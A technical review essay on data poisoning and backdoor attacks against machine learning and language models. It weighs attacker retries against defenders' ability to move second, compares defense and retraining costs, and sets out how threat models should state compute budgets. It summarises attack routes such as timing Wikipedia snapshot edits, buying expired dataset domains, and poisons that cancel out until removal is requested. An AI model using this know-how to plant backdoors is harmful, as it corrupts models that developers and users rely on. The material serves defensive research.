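Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already used the old version. Version 1.0, from April 2021, produced a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, the model it was designed to fool. But when half of a user's photos had been altered by the old version and half by the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%.

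Some of these failures occurred because the poisons transferred badly to models they were not made for, not because time had passed. The original Fawkes failed against every model tested, including older ones, except the one it targeted. Version 1.0 failed against MagFace, which was already a month old.

In a side experiment that tested the effect of time more directly, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered images to fool four image classifiers available in 2015. Another model from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly, while one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of unaltered images. Accuracy improved unevenly between those dates, and the images were test inputs rather than poisons, but the result suggests that old perturbations become less effective.

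Ben Zhao, who helped create Fawkes, told UChicago CS that people might find short-term countermeasures but that such tools would still matter in the long run. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three similar tools for artists, which alter artwork so that image generators can't learn its style. Simple techniques defeated all three, including adding noise to an image and then running it through a standard upscaler. The makers of Glaze, one of the three tools, released a version that resists those particular attacks, but it cannot protect pictures people have already downloaded.

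Since then, removing the protection has become even easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave general-purpose image models a protected picture and a prompt such as "Denoise the image". This got around the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and it beat specialized removal methods in the four cases that included a comparison. More capable models did better, so the protection on pictures already published will probably keep weakening.

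### Why waiting helps less against a hidden backdoor

A facial recognition company can detect a problem in its model by testing it on photos of people it knows. As Geiping and colleagues point out, defenders who can measure lost accuracy can adjust their training until the accuracy returns. But they have "no real way of noticing" targeted poisoning or backdoors, so they must choose a defense without adapting it to the poisons in their data.

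The two kinds of attacker also need different things. Let $D_i$ be the training method in cycle $i$, and let $C_i$ be the clean data available then. A privacy-seeking user who releases poisons $P$ needs

$$L_{\text{att}}\big(A_{D_i}(C_i \cup P)\big) \le t \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $t$ is again a loss low enough for the attacker's purposes. Someone planting a backdoor needs this to hold for only one $i$, as long as the victim deploys that model. If the user's altered photos have an 80% chance of fooling each new model, independently, the chance that they fool five in a row is $0.8^5$, or 33%. A saboteur with the same photos would probably be finished after the first model.

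Using only old data is also less attractive for most models than for facial recognition. A language model trained only on text from before the first known poisoning attack would contain no information about recent events. The developer also could not be sure that nobody had poisoned the older text.

New training methods may still remove a backdoor by accident, since even an unfamiliar form of data augmentation can weaken poisons. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that further training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. But a defender who never knew about the backdoor can't check whether it is gone, and the attacker may already have used it.

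A defender who chooses the defense, or some random part of it, after the data is final has an advantage that no compute budget can overcome. An attacker with $1 billion to spend on training runs in 2026 cannot test poisons against a defense that someone invents in 2028. The defender benefits from this even without detecting the poisons.

### Practice runs and real attempts

So far, "trial" has meant a private rehearsal, in which the attacker trains a model to see how a set of poisons performs. An attempt on the real victim also ends in a trained model, but it differs in almost every way that matters to the attacker:

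| | Rehearsal | Attempt on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the training run | The attacker | The victim |
| What limits the number | The attacker's compute budget | How often the victim collects data and trains |
| What the attacker can learn | Whether the poisons beat a copy of the defense | Whether they beat the real defense, if the attacker can query the model |
| Risk of discovery | Very low | The defender may find the poisons |

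*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, also treats how often the victim retrains and whether the attacker gets feedback from the model as separate attributes of a poisoning attack.

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) shows how little it takes to practice an attack in private. It attacks models that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive after deployment. The attacker sends every practice query to a stand-in model, so the real one receives nothing suspicious during practice. The only downside of extra queries is longer preparation, and the attack stopped improving after about 40.

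Failed attempts on the real victim carry more risk. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers attackers who take over the sensors that supply a model's data. These attackers can often compromise many identical devices with almost no extra effort, but if the victim notices, it may discard the whole training set. They may therefore do better with fewer or weaker poisons that go unnoticed.

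The victim pays for the training run, so a real attempt on a $100 million model gives the attacker a $100 million experiment for free. But for most attackers, these experiments come too slowly to replace rehearsals. An attack that needs 300 trials would take 300 years against a developer who trains once a year, and 25 years against one who trains every month. The attacker might speed this up by planting several sets of poisons at once, each with its own trigger, and testing all the triggers after the release. That would put more poisons in the data for the defender to find, and the sets might interfere with each other.

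### What gives an attacker more attempts

Periodic retraining is the most obvious source of extra attempts. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) assumes the attacker can choose to add poisons at the start of training or when the victim later updates the model. Timing can also make an attack stronger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), attackers who planned around the order in which data arrived did much better than those who ignored it.

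Attackers benefit from retraining only if their poisons stay in the data or they can add more. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn tasks one after another. Its attacker can poison the data for only one task and never sees the trained model, so it has a single attempt even though the victim trains many times.

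An attacker can get many attempts at poisoning a public dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but vandalism added just before the official copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The paper conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English copy with one try per article. An attacker who repeated the edit after each reversal could do better, although Wikipedia might block them. Wikipedia makes an English copy twice a month, so an attacker who misses one can try again less than three weeks later.

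They found a different weakness in datasets that contain only a list of image addresses. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, and some of those websites' domains have since expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a popular dataset. The researchers bought some domains themselves, without serving any poisoned images, and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets they were monitoring over six months.

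This weakens Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' assumption that poisons are fixed once someone has collected them. Each downloaded copy is still fixed, but the owner of the domain can change the images before the next download. An attacker who learns that the first victim's defense stopped the poisons can prepare new ones for the second victim. Dataset maintainers can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. Six of the datasets in the study now include these hashes.

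Rehearsals on a commercial fine-tuning service can closely resemble a real attempt. Muhamed and colleagues used such a service for their trials on Kimi-K2.5. If the victim fine-tunes through the same service, the attacker can practice on the same model, with any defense that the service applies to all its customers. But these trials, unlike rehearsals on private machines, run on the provider's computers, so the provider could look for customers who repeatedly upload small variations of the same suspicious data.

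Access to the finished model also helps the attacker, who can query it to see whether the backdoor works and then revise the poisons for the next training cycle. Cinà and colleagues note that attackers can refine an attack this way without knowing anything else about the model, but that most research on poisoning without inside knowledge has relied on stand-in models. There is therefore little evidence on how much attackers learn by querying a real victim's model.

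If a defense is public, the attacker can test attacks against it first, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed but doesn't add attempts. Users of Fawkes, who are the ones poisoning the data, have the same problem, because any company can train against a public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might prevent this by adding secret random choices for each user, though they know of no tool that does so successfully. Even then, a company could wait for better models.

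### The odds over five training cycles

Let $s$ be the chance that an attacker's poisons plant a working backdoor in any one training cycle. If the attacker gets $k$ attempts and their results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of success in each of five cycles, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Independence is a reasonable assumption if success depends mostly on luck, such as the victim's random seed, or if the attacker releases quite different poisons each time.

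The 20% may instead reflect the attacker's uncertainty about the defense. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the defense has a blind spot for this type of poison. The first attempt works if the blind spot exists, and all five fail if it doesn't. The attempts are then fully correlated, so the overall chance of success stays at 20% however many times the victim retrains.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that average success rates hide how much the difficulty varies from one target to another. Suppose half of all targets are impossible to hit and the other half give the attacker a 40% chance in each cycle. The average chance per attempt is still 20%, but someone who tries five times against one randomly chosen target succeeds

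$$0.5 \times \left(1 - 0.6^5\right) \approx 46\%$$

of the time. An attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can do better by giving up on the hard ones.

The risk of getting caught also lowers the attacker's chance of success. If the attempts are independent but half of all failures lead the defender to shut the attacker out, that chance falls from 67% to 33% over five cycles. So a defender can gain a lot from investigating suspicious data even when the poisons in it did no harm.

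A defense that raises the compute needed to rehearse an attack helps most when the attacker can't try repeatedly. Suppose that rehearsals would raise the attacker's chance of success on each attempt from 20% to 67%, and that the defense puts them beyond the attacker's compute budget. A one-shot attacker's chance falls from 67% to 20%. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.6% to 67%.

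Changing the defense in every cycle can also help an attacker who leaves the same poisons in the data. Poisons that fail against one defense may fail against it in all five cycles, but each new defense gives them another chance to succeed. If the attempts become fully independent, the changes benefit the defender only if they reduce the attacker's chance of success per cycle from 20% to below about 4.4%. The changes might well do that against a carefully rehearsed attack, because they make the rehearsals out of date. They are less likely to do so against simple poisons that never depended on a particular defense.

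### Adding time to the threat model

Most threat models limit the number of poisons but say nothing about when the attacker can release them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose two measures of timing. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the earliest and latest poisons, and collection ends at $t_{\text{end}}$, then

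$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

Adding 1 counts the first period as well as the last. If an attacker releases poisons from month 20 to month 22 and collection ends in month 24, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. If the attacker also deletes clean examples, their dates count in the same way.

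The measures depend on the attacker being unable to fake dates. This assumption is reasonable for a news site that stamps each article on publication. It fails if the defender dates an image by when a dataset listed its address, because an attacker can buy the expired domain years later and put a new image at that address. Wang and Feizi also allow defenders to date each example from when they first saw it, which would avoid this problem if defenders treat a changed image as a new example.

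If the dates on the data are trustworthy, a defender can limit the damage however many poisons the attacker adds. Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, is a form of partitioning with voting in which each partition covers a period of time. In the simplest version, the defender trains a new model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote. Suppose 15 of them put a headline in "politics" and 9 in "travel". An attack that lasts two months can change at most two votes, so "politics" still wins by at least 13 to 11, even if the attacker releases a million poisons and has unlimited compute. An attack that lasts three months could force a tie.

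Wang and Feizi tested the idea on nearly 192,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, simulating a news classifier updated monthly. With 24 models voting, they could prove that a sizable share of the predictions would withstand any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month's data classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

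The experiment also shows why a defender can't simply rely on older data. When a single model trained on the latest 12 months of data instead of only the latest month, its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%. Results on travel and college news improved, so how quickly data goes out of date depends on the subject.

Earliness also depends on how quickly an attacker can use compute to adapt to a defense. Suppose a developer announces a new defense six months before data collection ends, and an attacker needs two months of training runs to adapt to it. Poisons made for that defense can then have an earliness of at most about four months. If the developer uses temporal aggregation, those poisons can reach only about 4 of the 24 models. However, an attacker who runs rehearsals in parallel, as Muhamed and colleagues did, may need only hours to adapt.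 The limit on earliness would then depend almost entirely on when the developer announced the defense.

Patient attackers are harder to stop this way. An attacker who starts releasing poisons two years before collection ends, and keeps going, can reach all 24 models. But they would have to use poisons that don't depend on knowing the final defense, and the defender would have two years to find them. Wang and Feizi note that a threat model can limit earliness, duration and the number of poisons together, which lets a defender distinguish an attacker who publishes 10,000 poisons in a week from one who publishes ten a month for years.

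## What defending and retraining cost the defender

A training-time defense adds computation to every run, even if nobody has poisoned the data, and most defenses make the finished model somewhat less accurate. If poisons get through anyway, the defender also has to pay to remove them.

### What defenses add to training time and take from accuracy

Adversarial poisoning is slow because the defender keeps attacking the model during training. The version based on gradient matching takes five attack steps on each small batch of images before it updates the model. Geiping and colleagues timed the defense in a transfer-learning test, where the defender retrains only the last layer of an existing network. The defense increased training time 4.9-fold, from 8 minutes to 40, and reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%. When the defender trained the whole network from scratch, it increased training time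 16-fold, from 16 minutes to more than four hours, and reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%.

A drop in accuracy of about 3 points means the transfer-learning model mislabeled 11.4% of images instead of 8.0%, about 40% more mistakes. A defender could try to recover the lost accuracy with a larger model, but that takes compute too. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, doubled the width of an image classifier and gained one percentage point, while training time rose from 5.3 to 12.8 hours.

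Using a weaker setting for adversarial poisoning saves little training time. The main setting is the share of each batch that the defender turns into poisons. With a share of one quarter instead of three quarters, training still took 31 minutes, but the attack's success rate rose from 10% to 90%.

EPIC adds much less time. Searching for isolated examples takes time, but dropping them shortens training by leaving less data. In a 200-epoch test in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, training took 78 minutes without a defense, 110 minutes with EPIC's mildest setting and 88 minutes with its strictest. The strictest setting was probably faster than the mildest because it dropped more examples, but it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 87.1%, while the mildest lowered it to 92.5%.

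Such figures can vary a lot between tests. EPIC's designers also timed adversarial poisoning, on the same type of network and the same images, and found it took about 10 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 16. The two groups used different GPUs. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIC against gradient matching and reported 85% accuracy and a 10% attack success rate, compared with the 90% and 1% reported by EPIC's designers.

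Branch and colleagues propose PureVQ-GAN, a defense that rebuilds each image from 512 learned patterns, destroying the fine detail that poisons rely on. It processes an image in one pass instead of the hundreds of steps that earlier generative purifiers need, which they say makes it over 50 times faster. It reduced the success rate of gradient matching attacks from 44% to 0%, but also lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%.

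That speed comparison covers only the purifying. The defender first has to train the purifier for 100 epochs. The main version of the purifier has 300 million parameters, compared with about 11 million for the classifier it protects. The defender also has to purify the images the classifier receives after deployment. In the same tests, JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, also stopped gradient matching completely and left accuracy at 90.0%.

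*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam et al., 2025) describes a filter for fine-tuning small language models. The defender trains a temporary model, uses it to measure how strongly each word pushes examples toward the attacker's chosen label, and removes the examples that contain the most influential words. The filter added 19% to 32% to training time, or 24% on average. Across the six timed combinations of model and attack, the average attack success rate fell from 92% to 30%. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 points, and in one combination it rose by 15 points. But the defender has to know which label the attacker wants, or else repeat the word analysis for every label, and one of the datasets has 22 labels.

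### Voting saves training time but loses accuracy

Partitioning with voting can make training faster. Each of $k$ models trains on only $1/k$ of the data, so it can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each model by $\sqrt{k}$, which should divide the computation per example by about $k$. With 16 models on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But every prediction required running all 16 models, and labeling 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%. In return, the defender got a guarantee that can cover at most 8 poisons.

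*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 70% with 50 models, 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000. Total training time rose from about 75 minutes for 50 models to 300 for 1,000, because the models stayed the same size and each took some time to train however little data it received. A variant that first learned from all the images without their labels kept accuracy at 89% with 1,000 models, but it protects only against attackers who change labels.

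A defender can also use more compute to get a stronger guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train $d$ models instead of one. Each model's training set stays the same size on average, so the defender has to train and run $d$ times as many models.

| Defense | Training time, as a multiple of undefended training | Accuracy, without and with the defense | Attack success, without and with the defense |
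|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, last layer only | 4.9 | 92.0%, 88.6% | 100%, 10% |
| Adversarial poisoning, from scratch | 16 | 92.0%, 88.3% | 90%, 0% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 1.4 | 95.0%, 92.5% | 45%, 2% |
| EPIC, strictest setting | 1.1 | 95.0%, 87.1% | 45%, 1% |
| SCOUT, average of six tests | 1.24 | 86.9%, 88.4% | 92%, 30% |
| Voting with 16 models, 32 poisons | 0.55 | 52.5%, 18.3% | 70%, 23% |

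The rows come from different datasets and attacks, so they don't rank the defenses. None of the tests involved pretraining a large language model.

### Comparing the two sides' costs

Let an undefended victim-scale run cost 1 unit, and suppose a defense multiplies that by $h$. An attacker who does $n$ victim-scale runs with the defense on pays $nh$. The defender would have trained anyway, so the defense adds only $h - 1$ to each of the defender's $d$ runs. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's extra cost is

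$$\frac{nh}{d(h-1)}.$$

With adversarial poisoning at $h = 4.9$, an attacker who needs 100 runs uses 490 units of compute. A defender who trains once uses 3.9 extra units, so the ratio of attacker compute to extra defender compute is about 126. But few developers get everything right on the first run. If the defender does 20 runs while tuning the model and the defense, the extra compute is 78 units and the ratio falls to about 6.

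Proxy runs lower it again. Suppose the attacker replaces 90 of the 100 runs with proxies at 7.5% of the price, the ratio in Muhamed and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The attacker then pays for the equivalent of 16.75 full runs, or 82 units. The defender can use proxies too, by doing 19 of the 20 runs at the smaller size:

| | Defender does 1 run (3.9 extra) | Defender does 20 full runs (78 extra) | Defender does 1 full run and 19 proxies (9.5 extra) |
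|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker does 100 full runs (490) | 126 | 6.3 | 52 |
| Attacker does 10 full runs and 90 proxies (82) | 21 | 1.1 | 8.7 |

The defense is the same in all six cases, so a ratio between the attacker's and defender's compute means little without the number and size of each side's runs.

A high ratio can also mislead when the defense adds little to training. EPIC's mildest setting has $h = 1.4$, so 100 attacker runs against one defender run give a ratio of 350. That ratio is higher than 126, even though the attacker uses 140 units of compute instead of 490.

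Every developer who adopts a defense spends compute on it, while an attacker may be able to reuse one set of poisons. If 100 developers each spend 3.9 units to guard against the same attack, they spend 390 in total, not much less than the attacker's 490. Developers can also share some of the work. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with adversarial poisoning and then retrained its last layer on poisoned data with no defense. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defense stayed on and 100% when there was none. One organization could therefore train a defended base model that many others fine-tune with little compute.

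A defense can cost more than it saves even when the ratio favors the defender. The hypothetical developer who expected to lose $120 million a year to poisoning could save $20 million of that by stopping every hobbyist and criminal. If that developer trains one $100 million model a year, a defense with a 24% overhead costs $24 million, which is more than the saving. Adversarial poisoning, which multiplies the cost of training by 4.9, would add $390 million, more than three times the expected loss.

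### Finding the poisons and training again

A defender who learns after training that the data was poisoned has to find the poisoned examples and undo their effect. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, look for such examples in the data used to fine-tune models that summarize text. They estimate how much each training example influences the model's behavior on 1,000 clean documents, then check the most influential examples for warning signs, such as a gloomy summary of a cheerful article. For a model with 400 million parameters, scoring the data takes less than an hour on one GPU. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned.

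Retraining without the poisons works only if the defender finds enough of them. In the Anthropic study, 250 documents reliably planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If an attacker planted 500 and the defender finds half, the remaining 250 can plant the backdoor again, and the defender has paid for a full training run for nothing. The defender would have to find 80% of the 500 to get down to 100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) tested this case, with defenders who knew only some of the poisons. Full retraining healed 41% of the poisoning, while the paper's method, which weakens the backdoor inside the existing model, healed 94%.

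A defender can save money by going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and repeating only what came after it. The checkpoint has to come from before the first poison. If 250 poisons are spread at random through the data, the first one appears on average after $1/251$, or 0.4%, of training. On a $100 million run, starting from just before that point saves about $400,000.

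Training longer on clean data is also a slow way to remove a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by poisoning a model almost at the end of its pretraining and then finishing the schedule with clean data, and the backdoor faded only gradually.

Retraining part of the model helps if the defender has clean data. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reset some layers of a poisoned model to their values from before fine-tuning, then trained those layers on the same dataset with the poisoned examples removed. Retraining 78% of the parameters reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 23%, the same as retraining everything. Partial retraining probably saves less than 22% of the compute, because each example still has to pass through the whole model.

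Voting partly makes up for its poor accuracy by making retraining quicker. A known poison affects only one model, so the defender can retrain that model alone, and each of the 16 models in Wang and Feizi's test took 0.2 hours to train. This helps only when there are few poisons, since 250 scattered at random would almost certainly reach all 16 models.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining the model from scratch. Thota and Nilizadeh run training in reverse on the examples they flagged, which makes the model worse at reproducing them. On average, this undid 85% of the change in the model's behavior, with almost no loss in the usual measure of summary quality. It took a quarter to a sixth as much computation as full retraining. Against attackers who adapted to the defense, it undid 78% to 82% of the change.

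Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), however, tried several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and reported in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that the methods did not remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large compute budget. Thota and Nilizadeh's poisons changed the model's summaries without needing a trigger, so a defender could measure whether the summaries had recovered. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't check for recovery this way, so choosing unlearning to save money would be riskier.

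### Poisons that make removal expensive

An attacker can also try to increase the computation needed for recovery. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, starts from privacy laws that let people ask a company to erase their data, which may include the data's influence on trained models. For simple linear models, the company can make a quick update that approximates retraining. Each update may leave a small error, so the company tracks an upper bound on the total error. When that bound passes a threshold, the company must retrain from scratch, which takes about 1,000 times as long as an update.

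The attackers are users who make small changes to their data before the company trains on it. They choose changes that will add as much as possible to the error when the company removes the data, and later they ask for its removal. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, the company could normally handle 132 requests with quick updates before it had to retrain. With the attackers' data, it could handle about 8. If an update costs 1 unit and retraining costs 1,000, the average cost of a request rises from

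$$\frac{132 + 1000}{133} \approx 8.5 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{8.15 + 1000}{9.15} \approx 110,$$

or about 13 times as much. Preparing the attack took about 9 seconds. The model's accuracy stayed at about 95%, so an accuracy check would have revealed nothing.

The company can make its model less sensitive to individual examples, but this lowers its accuracy. When Marchant and colleagues raised the relevant setting tenfold, the company could handle 512 of the attackers' requests before retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.0%.

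They tested only linear models, but any developer who promises to retrain after finding poisons has a similar weakness. An attacker could plant harmless documents that look alarming, or just claim to have poisoned the data. For a few dollars, the attacker might force the developer of a $100 million model to either pay for another training run or keep a model that customers no longer trust.

Removing data can set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds poisons along with examples that cancel their effect, so the model behaves normally. The attacker later asks the developer to remove the canceling examples. Once the developer does so, the remaining poisons make the model mislabel the attacker's target.

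### When the defender cannot afford to move again

The defender's advantage of moving second is greatest when new defenses can be applied to old data, and that means training again. Let $R$ be the price of an undefended run, $h$ the new defense's multiple and $f$ the share of training that the defender has to repeat. Let $p$ be the chance that the current model contains a backdoor that the new defense would remove, and $L$ the loss that the backdoor would cause before the next scheduled model replaces this one. Retraining early is worthwhile if

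$$fhR < pL.$$

For a $50 fine-tuning run and a defense with $h = 4.9$, defending and retraining costs $245, so the defender can try each new defense as it appears. For a $100 million run, it costs $490 million. If the developer sees a 1% chance of a backdoor that would do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer will keep the old model. Even if the defense added only 24% to the cost of training, the total would be $124 million. The developer would need strong evidence of a backdoor to justify either expense.

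A developer in that position moves second only once per model, when it trains the model. Poisons released in 2026 for a model trained in 2027 have to beat the defenses available in 2027, but not those invented in 2028. The developer can apply a 2028 defense to its next scheduled model for an extra $(h-1)R$, so the danger lasts only until the old model is retired. A developer who can't afford even that extra cost gives up the advantage of moving second for the next model too.

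Lowering $f$ would keep some of the advantage. If a developer saves the least trusted sources for the last tenth of training, going back to a checkpoint from before those sources costs $49 million instead of $490 million. This order might help the attacker slightly, because late poisons have less time to fade. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the backdoor took hold equally quickly when the same poisons were given to checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end.

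## How to state a compute budget in a threat model

Developers can measure how much compute a defense uses, but they usually rely on the paper that introduced the defense for how much compute an attacker would need to break it. These papers often call an adaptive attack prohibitive or impractical without giving a figure that readers can check.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that every defense needs one because scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict them. The claim "breaking this defense takes too much compute" is not falsifiable, because if someone breaks the defense, its designers can always reply that they meant an attacker with less compute.

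A testable claim includes numbers. Let $S_D(k, C)$ be the highest attack success rate that anyone can reach against defense $D$ with $k$ poisons and compute $C$. The designers can then claim that

$$S_D(k, C) \le s,$$

for instance that no attacker with 250 poisons and 1,000 victim-scale runs succeeds more than 35% of the time. A single attack that stays within those limits and succeeds 40% of the time disproves the claim. An attack that takes 5,000 runs does not. Carlini and colleagues hold that researchers should test a defense under the threat model its designers stated, though they also value attacks that go beyond it, because these can show that the defense has limited use.

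The limits also have to describe a plausible attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 optimization steps but not 1,000, though a similar limit on training runs can be realistic if each run is expensive.

Threat models for poisoning tend to specify the attacker's data budget precisely but leave the compute budget vague. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker changes exactly 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%), but the paper describes the attacker's compute only as enough to train "expert models" on the images. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests seven poison budgets, from 0% to 20% of the data, with five random seeds each. Researchers could vary the compute budget in the same way.

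### What each unit leaves out

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, estimate compute with a common approximation. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2ND$ floating-point operations and a backward pass about $4ND$. Training needs both, so one run of the company's model takes

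$$6ND = 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^8 = 4.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second needs 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. At $2 an hour, that is $6.67. A thousand runs take $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 3,300 GPU-hours and $6,700.

The estimate is for one pass through the data, and three passes would triple it. Testing the finished model on 100,000 tokens adds $2ND = 1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 0.03% of the training run.

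The same attack can look cheap or expensive depending on the unit:

| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Oracle queries | The size of each trial, and any computation between trials |
| Victim-scale runs | The price of a run |
| Floating-point operations | How efficiently the attacker's hardware performs them |
| GPU-hours | The type of GPU and how much of its speed the attacker can use |
| Dollars | The date, and any hardware the attacker can use for free |
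| Elapsed time | How many machines the attacker has |

Oracle queries are easy to count, but the count doesn't distinguish 1,500 three-minute trials from 1,500 pretraining runs. It also omits other work. Muhamed and colleagues score 500,000 candidate poison sets in each round of their search, and this adds no queries because it involves no fine-tuning. The omission is reasonable in their case because scoring a set takes much less compute than training on it, but it would matter if an attacker replaced most of the training runs with a very large prediction model.

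Elapsed time is the easiest measure to misread because it depends on how many GPUs the attacker uses at once. The 1,000 runs take 139 days on one GPU but could finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes on 1,000 GPUs. Only steps that must happen in order set a firm minimum. If the attacker works in ten rounds and plans each one from the results of the last, the search takes at least 33 hours, unless splitting each run across several GPUs makes it faster.

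In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared jailbreak attacks by measuring each one's compute in total operations. One of the attacks normally stops after a minute, which makes its strength depend on the machine, so they gave it a different stopping rule. Some attacks stopped before using their whole budget, so a paper should report both the compute an attack was allowed and the compute it used.

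### Which figures survive falling prices

This table shows how the cost of the 1,000-run attack would change under four developments, taken one at a time:

| Development | Runs | Operations | GPU-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,300 | $6,700 |
| GPU rental prices halve | 1,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,300 | $3,300 |
| GPUs become twice as fast at the same hourly price | 1,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,700 | $3,300 |
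| The victim finds a way to train with half the operations | 1,000 | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,700 | $3,300 |
| Someone finds an attack that needs only 100 runs | 100 | $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 330 | $670 |

A budget stated as a number of victim-scale runs stays accurate longest, since only a better attack or better proxies reduce that number, but readers can't tell from it who could afford the attack. They can tell from a dollar figure, though it goes out of date fastest. A count of operations stays accurate longer than a dollar figure because it doesn't depend on hardware prices, but not as long as a number of runs because it depends on how the victim trains.

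A paper should state the attacker's budget as a number of victim-scale runs and in one absolute measure, either operations or dollars with a date and an hourly price. If it also gives the model's size, the number of tokens and the speed of the hardware, readers can work out the other measures and update them later.

Stating the budget in a second unit can also expose mistakes. Howe and colleagues' code sometimes undercounted operations for their largest Pythia model when it ran on several GPUs. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of data, so a fixed number of attack steps should take the same share of pretraining compute at every size. The researchers could use this relationship to correct the count.

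### Proposals for including compute

Muhamed and colleagues make the most direct proposal for stating a compute budget in a poisoning threat model. They set an oracle budget $B$, the maximum number of complete trials the attacker may run, and ask for the best poison set that a search can find within it. They conclude that claims about a fine-tuning pipeline's vulnerability mean little unless researchers state this budget and test under it. A defender also needs to know the size and price of each trial.

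In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) add computing time to the usual budget for adversarial examples:

$$B(x) = \ell_p(x) + \theta \, T(x).$$

Here $\ell_p(x)$ measures how much the attacker changed the input, $T(x)$ is the time the attack took, and $\theta$ is how much the attacker cares about time. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the standard threat model, which ignores time. An attacker who cares twice as much about time as about the size of the change has $\theta = 2$.

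Adding the size of a change to the time it takes suits an attacker who can trade one for the other, but the total can hide a limit that matters. If time is weighted by $\theta = 2$, a change of 0.1 that takes 0.1 units of time and a change of 0.28 that takes 0.01 units both total 0.3. If the defender notices any change above 0.2, only the first attack works. Similarly, extra compute doesn't help a poisoner who can edit only ten web pages. A threat model for poisoning should therefore limit poisons and compute separately.

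Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones, and none was the best at every budget. So they plotted the best result that any attack achieved at each budget, then ranked the attacks by how closely they followed that line. A poisoning study could compare attacks in the same way, because the best method for an attacker with 10 trials may be a poor choice for one with 5,000.

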